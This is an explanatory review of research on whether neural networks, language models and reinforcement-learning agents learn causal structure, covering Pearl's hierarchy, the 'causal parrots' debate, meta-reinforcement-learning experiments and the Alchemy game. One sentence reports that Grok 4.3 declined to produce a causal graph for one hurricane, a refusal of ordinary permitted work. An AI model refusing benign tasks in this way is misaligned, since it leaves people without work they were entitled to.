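# Evidence on whether neural networks and AI agents learn causal structure

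## What it means to learn causal structure

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of data or earn a high reward, and it can do this without any notion of cause. For example, a network can predict survival from hospital records by using whatever correlates with survival in them, and its predictions will be good as long as the hospital carries on as before. If the hospital deliberately changes its treatment, good predictions have to be based on what affects what, which is called causal structure. Researchers disagree about how much causal structure trained networks and AI agents (systems that choose actions as well as giving answers) learn, and part of the disagreement is about terminology.

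### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, since adding a variable between A and B can make A an indirect cause of B. A structural causal model consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents influences on the variable that the diagram leaves out.

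The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the cooking of the meat depends on the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, the flame is low whatever the knob and the igniter are doing. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this formalism, writes it as do(X = x). The intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. On the graph, it removes the arrows into X. In the grill example, the meat comes out rare but the gas knob stays where it was, because a change spreads only from causes to effects.

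Observational data are records of a system that nobody intervened in. The main problem in inferring causes from them is confounding, in which a common cause makes two variables correlate when neither affects the other, or distorts the correlation when one does. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, use the example of exercise and heart health. Age influences both, so if a survey finds that active people have healthier hearts, the difference combines the effect of exercise with the effect of being younger.

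Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels. The lowest is association (which things occur together), the second is intervention (what happens if we act), and the highest is counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different).

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, built an imaginary population of patients in which the three levels give very different results for the same drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this population. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everybody were given the drug and 40% if nobody were. The drug looks good in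 the records because the people who get it were mostly going to live. Of the patients who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it. No trial can measure that last figure directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the paper calculates it from the equations that define the population.

Structural models are one of several ways to formalize causality. Many statisticians instead use "potential outcomes", the results a person would have under each treatment. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares the main frameworks, starting from the point that any causal inference needs assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

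### One table, several causal models

Suppose a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X and Y each copy Z with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The data include only X and Y.

Someone who sees X = 1 can infer that Z is 1 with probability 0.9. Y is then 1 either because Z is 1 and Y copied it correctly, or because Z is 0 and Y copied it wrongly:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

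If we now set X to 1 by hand, Z is still a fair coin and Y still depends only on Z, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5. X is a correlate of Y, meaning that it goes along with Y in the data but has no effect on it.

A second model has no Z. X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.82. Both models produce exactly this table of observations:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
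| X = 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

In the second model, though, X causes Y, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82. A network trained on a billion rows of X and Y would learn the four numbers very precisely, but those numbers don't determine whether the answer is 0.82 or 0.5.

Experiments can likewise leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and X is known to cause Y. One possible mechanism is that Y equals X in 82% of cases and is the opposite of X in the other 18%. Another is that Y equals X in 64% of cases and is set by a fair coin, regardless of X, in the other 36%. Every experiment on X and Y would give the same results under either mechanism. But the mechanisms differ on what Y would have been had X been 0, in a case where both were actually 1. Y would certainly have been 0 under the first mechanism, but under the second it would still have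 been 1 with probability 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22.

### What observations can settle

Recording Z only partly resolves the ambiguity. X and Y are independent once Z is known, as the graph X ← Z → Y implies, but the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y imply the same thing. Bareinboim and colleagues work through those two chains. If each step has a 0.1 probability of a copying error, their formulas give P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) as 0.82 for the first chain and 0.5 for the second, from identical observations.

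Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same cases of two unlinked variables pointing to a third. So X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to the other three graphs with the same links, because only in this graph are X and Y independent until one conditions on Z. Verma and Pearl also extended the test to graphs with hidden common causes, which makes the equivalence classes larger. For example, when the data include only X and Y, the graphs X → Y, X ← Y and X ← Z → Y are all equivalent.

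Even finding the right class requires an assumption, usually called faithfulness, that the independencies in the data come from the graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. For example, if X raises Y along one path and lowers it by exactly the same amount along another, X and Y will look unrelated.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general result, called the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of the observations leaves some interventional questions open, and complete knowledge of all interventions leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves. Without causal assumptions, then, observations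 do not in general settle what happens when we act. More data of the same kind cannot change this, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

Observations do narrow the answer. In the table above, half of all cases already have X = 1, so setting X to 1 changes nothing for them. Those that also have Y = 1 make up 0.41 of the total. For the other half, the table doesn't show what Y would have been if X had been set to 1. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 0.91, a range that includes both 0.5 and 0.82.

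Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against taking the theorem as a general impossibility result. With suitable assumptions an interventional answer becomes identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Time order is one such assumption. Suppose that Z comes before X and X before Y, and that there are no further hidden causes. Then the three-column table singles out X ← Z → Y, and one can compute the effect of setting X by averaging over Z:

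P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues use the same formula to remove the effect of age from the link between exercise and heart health. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) states exactly how much knowing the graph helps in models with yes-or-no variables and independent noise. If every combination of values has positive probability, a program of fixed length can compute all the interventional answers from the graph and the observations.

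Assumptions about the equations can also help identify the direction of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, observational data on two variables are enough to show which is the cause, provided that they have no hidden common cause. For yes-or-no variables like X and Y, with no assumptions about the equations, such data can identify only the equivalence class.

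The direct way to tell these models apart is to experiment. If we set X to 1 many times and count how often Y is 1, we can soon distinguish the models that predict 0.5 and 0.82. When there are no hidden common causes, experiments that each intervene on one variable can always recover the whole graph, though this may require intervening on all but one of the variables.

If a network trained on passive records of X and Y gives the right answer about do(X = 1), and not by luck, the answer must have come partly from something other than those records. The designers may have built in an assumption, the network may have been able to act during training, or the training text may have already contained the answer.

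### Four meanings of "learning causal structure"

In the loosest sense, a system has learned causal structure if it can state known causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that there are two very different ways to learn this fact. A researcher can collect pairs of altitudes and temperatures from cities and mountain ranges and work out the causal direction from the numbers, or can read about it in an encyclopedia. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, learns such facts from text, so it may be able to tell which of two variables is the cause from their names alone. According to *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026), most work on finding causes with language models relies on such stored knowledge, which doesn't help when the variables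 have no meaningful names.

Inferring structure from new evidence is harder. The system gets unfamiliar variables, with data or a chance to experiment, and has to find as many of the causal arrows between them as the evidence determines. Dasgupta and colleagues designed their tests to isolate this ability. Each episode used a randomly drawn graph of five variables, one of them hidden. None of the test graphs appeared in training, so the network could not have relied on memorised facts about particular graphs.

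A third meaning concerns what the network represents internally. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function can read the state of the world from its internal activity and no equally simple function could read it from the raw input. Perfect performance is not enough, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. Their criteria deliberately cover only the state of the world and leave out the effects of actions. Representing causal structure therefore requires more than meeting these criteria, since a network could represent Z by keeping a running estimate of it without representing the arrows from Z to X and Y.

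Finally, learning causal structure can mean using it to choose actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman, Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If she intervenes to set whether she eats one, the chance is 0.26 either way. An agent that acts on the correlation gives up bananas without lowering the risk of a migraine. It might do so even if it could explain that bananas do not cause migraines. This mismatch between what a model can correctly state and how it then acts is a knowing-doing gap.

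Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the others, and failure is also hard to interpret. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that a language model's wrong answers do not show whether it never learned a causal pattern in training or learned it but could not apply it.

### Proxies

The distinction between predicting and acting matters most when someone optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Suppose the goal is Y = 1, and Y is slow and expensive to measure, while X is quick and cheap. If Z causes both, X is still a good proxy for choosing among existing cases, since 82% of those with X = 1 will also have Y = 1. But forcing X to 1 in every case leaves Y = 1 in only half of them, the same share as before, even though the measured score is now perfect. This failure is called causal Goodhart. If X caused Y instead, the same intervention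 would raise that share to 82%. The original table can't show which of these two results to expect.

### Five views of what training delivers

Zečević and colleagues hold that language models recite causal facts that people have already written down. Dasgupta and colleagues hold that an agent can learn causal reasoning itself if it is trained by reinforcement learning on many different tasks and can intervene in them. Other researchers argue that a network can learn how to experiment by watching others do it, without acting during training. A broader claim is that any agent that performs well across enough changes in its environment must already contain a causal model. A more skeptical view is that a network cannot even find the right variables in a real scene without suitable interventions in its data or strong assumptions.

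These views often concern different senses of "learning", so not all of them directly conflict. They differ on whether passive data can be enough to learn causal structure, whether good performance proves that a system has an internal causal model, and whether a system that has causal knowledge will act on it.

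## The view that language models recite causal facts

Language models answer many causal questions correctly, although they learn mainly by predicting text. Zečević and colleagues attribute the correct answers to the training text, which states causal facts such as the effect of altitude on temperature. They call such models "causal parrots" and conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error.

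### How text can answer questions about interventions

Their main example is a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.79), and national wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption (X = 1) with probability 0.5 and, independently, many laureates (Y = 1) with probability 0.5. A poor country has neither. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption therefore have many laureates. But making every country eat more chocolate would leave the prizes as they were:

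P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Records of X and Y alone cannot show whether the answer is 0.5 or 0.25. A second model has a single variable W, whose value is the graph X ← Z → Y, where Z is wealth. An article explaining that wealth drives both chocolate consumption and prizes is an observation of W. Anyone who reads it learns that X has no effect on Y, so the answer is 0.25. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a meta structural causal model, meaning that its observational data can be used to answer interventional questions about another model.

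In the altitude example, the sentence "altitude affects temperature" and the question "does altitude affect temperature?" do not cause each other, since editing one would not change the other. They appear together in text because the same physical fact underlies both. A model that learns this correlation will answer the question correctly. It will also learn false statements if people write them often enough, which would explain why models are right about some causes and wrong about others.

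### What the parrot experiments found

Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta model behind the training text and showing that its facts are the answers that score best on the training objective. Zečević and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the answers one would expect from the training text. They used GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later added GPT-4, all of which are now several generations old.

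Twenty of the questions described a chain of causes ("A causes B", "B causes C") and asked whether an earlier event in the chain causes a later one. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. Answering yes every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all twenty correctly. On 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table when a ball rolls off it, GPT-3 scored 61% and GPT-4 92%. Zečević and colleagues suspect that some of these questions were in GPT-4's training data, because an earlier version of their paper was online when OpenAI trained the model.

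A smaller set of chain questions is harder to explain as recitation. Six of them concerned invented things with names like "Quab" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 got all six right and GPT-3 got none. GPT-4 could not have found what these things cause in an encyclopedia, so it must have applied a general rule about causal chains to the premises in the question. It may well have learned the rule from text, but applying a rule to new premises is more than reciting a fact.

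The remaining experiments needed only recall. Zečević and colleagues took six small causal graphs and asked the models about every pair of variables in five different wordings, without supplying any data. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that are found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. GPT-3 scored between 0.11 and 0.47, and GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of the graphs. The sixth graph describes a burglar alarm that may lead John or Mary to phone, and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about these people. Rewording the questions could change GPT-3's graph considerably.

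Zečević and colleagues conclude that the models are weak parrots, meaning that they fail to repeat much of what their training text contains. But these scores only modestly support the conjecture, because a model that reasoned badly about causes could give the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Pearl's argument and his change of mind

Pearl had earlier argued for a stricter limit in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the science writer Dana Mackenzie. They argued that machine learning was still at the level of association because it fits functions to observed data, and that a trained system therefore cannot correctly answer questions about interventions, let alone counterfactuals. On social media, Pearl also dismissed large language models as "castles in the air".

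In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether the assessment still held after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl said it did not, because his proof had not allowed for training data that contain causal information, which a program can cite "without experiencing any of the underlying data". He had tried ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked what would have happened if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died because the second soldier would have fired. Pearl still said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. He expected it to need prompting all over again on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

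The causal hierarchy theorem does not show that language models are unable to answer causal questions, because it concerns observations of a system, not text about that system. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a loophole, yet they also list the theorem among their reasons for believing that language models are not causal. By their own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. Their claim that language models "are not causal" therefore depends on a further distinction between knowing a causal fact and understanding it, where understanding means something like having inferred the fact from measurements.

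Besides statements of causal facts, text also contains reports of what happened when somebody intervened, such as the results of a drug trial. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about Pearl's argument, makes a similar point about data in which agents have some information, decide, act and see the outcome. From enough such reports, a network could in principle learn to predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried. The causal parrots conjecture implies that language models do not do this.

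### The case for recalled knowledge

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, 2023) drew more favourable conclusions from similar behaviour. One of its tests used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods infer which variable is the cause from measurements of each pair, but the language models achieved high accuracy from the variables' names alone. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed the best statistical methods on several public datasets.

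Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Tübingen collection by showing them part of each row and asking for the rest. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 recalled 61% of the missing cells and 25% of whole rows, and GPT-3.5 recalled 58% and 19%. The survey concludes from the gap between these figures and the models' accuracy that memorisation mattered little. But the check detects only memory of this table, and a model that had never seen it could still have learned from other texts that altitude affects temperature.

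Zečević and colleagues object to the collection itself, whose creators do not guarantee that every listed direction is correct. One pair consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk at that time. The researchers doubt that a correct guess about such a pair is much evidence of causal understanding.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Zečević and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues accept correlations between causal facts as a reasonable explanation of their results. Both groups think stored causal knowledge is useful, and Zečević and colleagues recommend using it to give other methods a head start. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) compare language models to a combination of experts in many fields. They say the models can answer from existing knowledge but can't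 yet discover much that is new.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model that only recites can still be useful. Most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, and the model can fill in the familiar part of the graph. They tested this on a graph of Alzheimer's disease, using GPT-4 and a standard statistical method called PC, which removes the link between two variables when the data show them to be independent. GPT-4 alone scored an F1 of 0.56 and PC alone scored 0.51. When PC had to keep the arrows that GPT-4 proposed, the score rose to 0.66.

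### Evidence that the answers come from text

Feng and colleagues could test the recital view more directly because they used OLMo and BLOOM, two language models whose training text is public. The statement that smoking causes lung cancer appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and the reverse statement 99 times. In general, the more often a causal relation appeared, the more accurate the models were about it. The models were also less confident in a correct relation when the reverse statement was relatively common.

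Frequency may correlate with accuracy without causing it, since people may write most often about the relations that are easiest to work out. To test whether frequency itself matters, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one up to 1,000 times into ordinary documents, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy again rose with the number of insertions. This is good evidence that repetition in text produces correct causal answers, at least in a model with 7 billion weights, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

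Models can also pick up cues unrelated to the facts. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes models that treat whatever a text mentions first as the cause. In the Pile, a large public collection of training text, the cause came first in about 61% of the passages that mentioned both the cause and the effect in a common causal relation.

Models given both variable names and data may make little use of the data. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine causal discovery datasets. Without background knowledge about the variables, its score fell on all nine, dropping from 0.99 to 0.12 on a dataset about cement. Removing the numerical data instead left the cement score at 0.97 and raised four of the other scores.

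Newer models still rely on prior knowledge in this way. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) gave models hundreds of posts from the time of two hurricanes, chosen because they were irrelevant to the disasters, and asked for a causal graph of each disaster. GPT-5.5 must have used prior knowledge to produce its graphs, which had F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.41. Grok 4.3 declined to produce a graph for one of the hurricanes.

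A language model can draw on prior knowledge without remembering the particular answer. *DMCD* (2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. The model could not complete distinctive sentences from the test graphs' source papers, and further probes also suggested that it was interpreting the descriptions rather than recalling the graphs.

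### Causal facts newer than the training data

If models only recite causal facts, they should do badly on facts first published after their training data were collected. Testing this requires facts that are new to the model, because a model told to ignore what it has learned since some date goes on using that knowledge. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks built from recent biomedical papers, avoids such instructions for this reason.

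In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models on causal questions built from BBC and Guardian articles published from January to April 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, scored 99% on COPA, a causal test from 2011 or earlier, but 76% on the easier version of the new test and 69% on the harder one. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve stored causal knowledge.

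But the tests differ in more than age. The harder version includes false cause-effect pairs written to mislead, and GPT-3.5 generated the questions. The new questions also came with background passages, so they partly tested reading. Claude 3 Opus did better on a recent test made of ChatGPT-generated text (93%) than on an older one called e-CARE (86%). If novelty were the main difficulty, one would expect the opposite.

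Srivastava and colleagues used entire causal graphs. They first showed that GPT-4 had memorised some of the standard ones: given only the name of the "Cancer" dataset, it listed all the variables. They then tested a version of GPT-4 with a 2021 cutoff on four graphs that experts had published later. On Asia, a small standard graph from the 1990s, the same method scores an F1 of 0.93. The results on the new graphs were much lower:

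| Graph | Variables | Arrows | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.56 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Covid-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 |

On the respiratory graph, 90% of the arrows GPT-4 drew were correct, but it found only 45% of the true ones. The best purely statistical method scored 0.28 on data simulated from that graph. The drop from 0.93 on the old graphs suggests that memorisation had inflated the earlier scores. The remaining success is harder to interpret, because a new graph can consist largely of old facts. For example, doctors knew long before 2021 that age affects the brain. The low scores are also partly due to the answer key. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the graph contains the arrows that at least two of them accepted.

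*Causal Understanding by LLMs* compared how seven small models performed on old and new text. The models classified the relations in more than 18,000 sentences from medical papers, half from the Pile and half published after 2024. The paper attributes their poor results to a lack of structured causal representation rather than to having seen too few causal examples. One of the models, Qwen-7B, was over 95% confident on average but picked the correct answer out of four only 33% of the time.

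The most demanding test so far used current models and the results of real experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large the effects of the interventions would be. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The models had no web access, and the results first appeared after their training cutoffs.

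GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also tended to give wider ranges for the effects they predicted less accurately.

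Leaks are unlikely to explain the result, though Vivalt cannot fully exclude them. She searched for earlier disclosures and prompted the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported none for the papers she kept, though they did report results for some papers she had already excluded. They still beat the benchmark when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had forecast best. A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only studies with detailed plans and results that matched the questions, and such studies may be easier to forecast than most.

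These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the strict form of the conjecture, in which a model is right only if its training data contained the fact, because no training text gave the size of these effects. They are compatible with a weaker version. The models' training data presumably included reports of thousands of earlier experiments, from which the models could have learned how descriptions of treatments correlate with reported results. They would still have learned a correlation in text, as Zečević and colleagues propose, but one that extends to interventions whose outcomes nobody had yet written down.

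## The view that agents learn causal reasoning by intervening

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network from scratch on thousands of small artificial systems, so it could not have learned about causation from text. They rewarded it for predicting what interventions would do. They report that it learned to draw causal conclusions from new data, choose useful experiments and answer counterfactual questions, although they had not built in any rules of causal inference.

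### Learning how to learn

The method is meta-reinforcement learning, which uses reward to train a network on many different tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network trained on the same causal graph in every episode can learn a fixed way of acting that suits that graph. If every episode has a new graph, no fixed way of acting works well, so the network can get more reward only by using early observations in an episode to choose later actions.

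This involves two loops of learning. The outer loop slowly adjusts the network's weights over a very large number of episodes, which in effect produces a learning procedure. The inner loop runs within one episode, while the weights stay the same. At each step, the network receives the latest observation, its own last action and the last reward, and updates an internal memory. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the network stores what it learns about a new graph only in this memory.

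Dasgupta and colleagues trained an LSTM, a standard kind of network with memory, with an actor-critic algorithm. In this method, the network learns to predict its reward and becomes more likely to take actions that earn more than it predicted.

### The quiz

Each system had five variables, and each variable was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight from one variable to another was -1, 0 or 1, which gives 59,049 possible graphs. The agent could not observe one of the variables, which had no causes of its own and could act as a confounder.

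Each episode had four information steps and a quiz step. In each information step, the agent chose a visible variable, and the environment set it to 5 and showed the result. In the quiz step, the environment set a random visible variable to -5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns -1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at -5 earns 0. To earn more, the agent has to know which variables the intervention pushes up. The test used 408 new graphs, consisting of 12 random graphs and every version of them with the variables relabelled.

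Suppose that P affects J with weight -1 and that P has no causes. P has variance 0.01. J has variance 0.02, because it adds its own noise to P's, and the covariance of P and J is -0.01. If we observe that J is -5, the expected value of P is

E[P | J = -5] = (-0.01 / 0.02) × (-5) = 2.5.

Half of J's unusual value is probably due to P and half to J's own noise. But if someone sets J to -5, we learn nothing about P, so its expected value stays at 0.

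To see how this affects the quiz, add a variable Q that equals P plus noise and a variable K that equals -J - P - Q plus noise. The expected values are then:

| | P | Q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| J observed to be -5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| J set to -5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A player who relies on correlations picks P or Q and earns nothing on average. The right choice is K, which earns 5.

### Three experiments

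In the first experiment, the agent could choose a variable and see a sample from the undisturbed system in which that variable happened to be 5, but it could not intervene. Dasgupta and colleagues compared it with a calculated player that knew all the correlations exactly and always picked the variable with the highest expected value given the observation. The agent earned more (p = 0.00006, the chance of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good), but only when the variable set in the quiz had a direct cause, visible or hidden. Without one, observing the variable and setting it give the same predictions, so the calculated player is already optimal.

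Observations alone do not generally determine what an intervention will do, so the agent must have relied on assumptions from its training. Some came from the quiz, which rewarded correct predictions about real interventions. Others may have come from how the researchers generated the graphs, because arrows ran only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables. If the network received the variables in that order, as the description implies, it could learn that a later variable never causes an earlier one. It still had to estimate the effects in each new graph.

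In the second experiment, the agent could intervene during the information steps. This made only a marginal difference overall (p = 0.06), but it clearly helped in the confounded cases (p = 0.00001), where the variable in the quiz shared the hidden cause with another variable.

The third experiment tested counterfactual reasoning. The agent had to pick the variable that would have been highest in the last information step if the environment had instead set the quiz variable to -5. The quiz therefore reused the noise from that step. Suppose two variables both have an expected value of 5 in the quiz, but in the last step one was 0.1 above the value predicted from its causes and the other was 0.1 below. The first is then the better choice by 0.2. The agent in this experiment earned more than the agent in the second one (p = 0.00002), but only when variables tied on average and the noise determined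 which was higher. Because the noise was so small, each correct choice in these cases gained little.

### What the controls rule out

In all three experiments, agents that chose their information steps at random did worse than the trained agents, so the trained agents had learned which data were worth collecting. An agent without memory earned only 0.08 per quiz, about what it would get by avoiding the variable at -5, so the other agents' success depended on what they learned during the episode. Using 5 in the information steps and -5 in the quiz also kept agents from succeeding by repeating the choice that had produced the highest value before. The main results held in further tests with quadratic effects and with six variables, which allow about 14 million graphs.

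But none of these controls shows that the agent represents a causal graph. An agent that can intervene has an easier method. The effects are linear, so setting J to -5 has on average exactly the opposite effect of setting it to 5. With four visible variables and four information steps, the agent can set each variable once and remember the results. If the quiz then sets J to -5, the agent can pick the variable that was lowest when J was 5. It would then know what interventions do, but a simple table could store that knowledge. The first experiment is harder to explain this way, because the agent saw no intervention before the quiz.

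Another limitation is that the training and test graphs come from one small family, with the same kind of equations, the same noise and the same number of variables. *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Annadani, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy to choose interventions in systems with ten variables, then tested it on systems outside the training family. A separate network, itself trained on simulated data, guessed the graph from the results, and the policy was rewarded when the guess improved. After ten interventions, the policy scored about 76 on a measure of how many entries in the graph were correct, compared with about 72 for random interventions.

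The policy stayed ahead of random choice without retraining when the researchers changed the type of graph, the equations and the noise. Its lead shrank as the number of variables rose to 30. In a simulation of gene activity with about 74% of the data missing, it was no better than random on systems larger than those in training. So a learned way of choosing experiments can carry over to other families of graphs, but its advantage over random choice is modest.

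### Actions that are not ready-made

Both groups gave their agents an action that sets a chosen variable. A robot can only move its own body, and must learn which movements count as interventions. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) used meta-reinforcement learning to study agents that are not given an action for setting variables.

Lansdell began with three variables that switch on and off. In one model, the first variable triggers the second, which then triggers the third. In the other, the first triggers both, the third after a longer delay. The two models can look the same to an observer unless something from outside switches on the second or third variable. Lansdell showed the agent blurred images of such systems and rewarded it for naming the right model. The agent failed when there were no outside disturbances, learned in about 50,000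 trials when there were disturbances but the images did not mark them, and learned within a few thousand when the images did.

A second task took place in a room of five by five squares, with buttons on three sides and a door on the fourth. Only one button opened the door, and which one changed from trial to trial. The agent first watched an object bounce around for 20 steps and occasionally press the right button. It then had 10 steps to press that button itself and reach the door, too few to try all three. After about 200,000 trials, it usually succeeded. The object moved at random and could move diagonally, which the agent could not do, so the agent was not copying it.

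The agent had learned to turn an observed relationship into a sequence of its own movements. But the task did not require it to tell a cause from a correlate, because nothing else could have caused the door to open. The agent could just remember which button the object was touching when the door opened. Lansdell also notes that he did not test whether the agent could divide a scene into objects and manipulate one of them in isolation.

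### A failure in a larger world

DeepMind researchers built a harder test, a game called *Alchemy*, two years after the work of Dasgupta and colleagues (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021). In the game, an agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable. The eight possible kinds of stone are like the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the edges. The rules for what each potion does, called the chemistry, stay the same for ten trials and then change. There are 167,424 chemistries, but some principles hold in all of them. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects.

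Two strong agents of the time scored 156 and 140. A strategy of dipping stones at random until one reached the maximum value scored 146, and a program that kept track of every chemistry consistent with the evidence scored 284. The higher-scoring agent did no better on a purely symbolic version of the game, even after a billion training episodes, so poor vision and clumsy movement were not the main problem.

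Wang and colleagues then found that the better agent's actions produced enough evidence to identify the chemistry, but the agent did not use that evidence. It used as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, and its choices fitted a model that ignored the opposite pairs. When the researchers gave it the chemistry as an input in the symbolic game, it scored almost as well as the ideal program. The agent could therefore act on the causal structure but had not learned to infer it.

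The most effective remedy without this extra information was an additional training task, which included reporting how many stones and potions of each kind were present. It brought the agent close to the ideal score in the symbolic game, so the network could learn the task, but reward alone had not been enough. One possible reason is that training gets stuck on random dipping because it already earns about half the ideal score. In the quiz of Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, a player that ignores the information steps scores about zero.

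Newer systems have done better on Alchemy without any training on it. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, gave language models a text version of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, both released in 2025, beat the random strategy, though no model improved significantly over the ten trials. When the researchers prompted the models to summarise their observations after each trial, all except o4-mini improved. Each condition had only ten episodes.

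### Training on billions of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent applied meta-reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a simulated 3D world with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent often could not see the rules and had to discover them by experimenting. It kept its memory when a task restarted, so it could use the results of one trial in the next.

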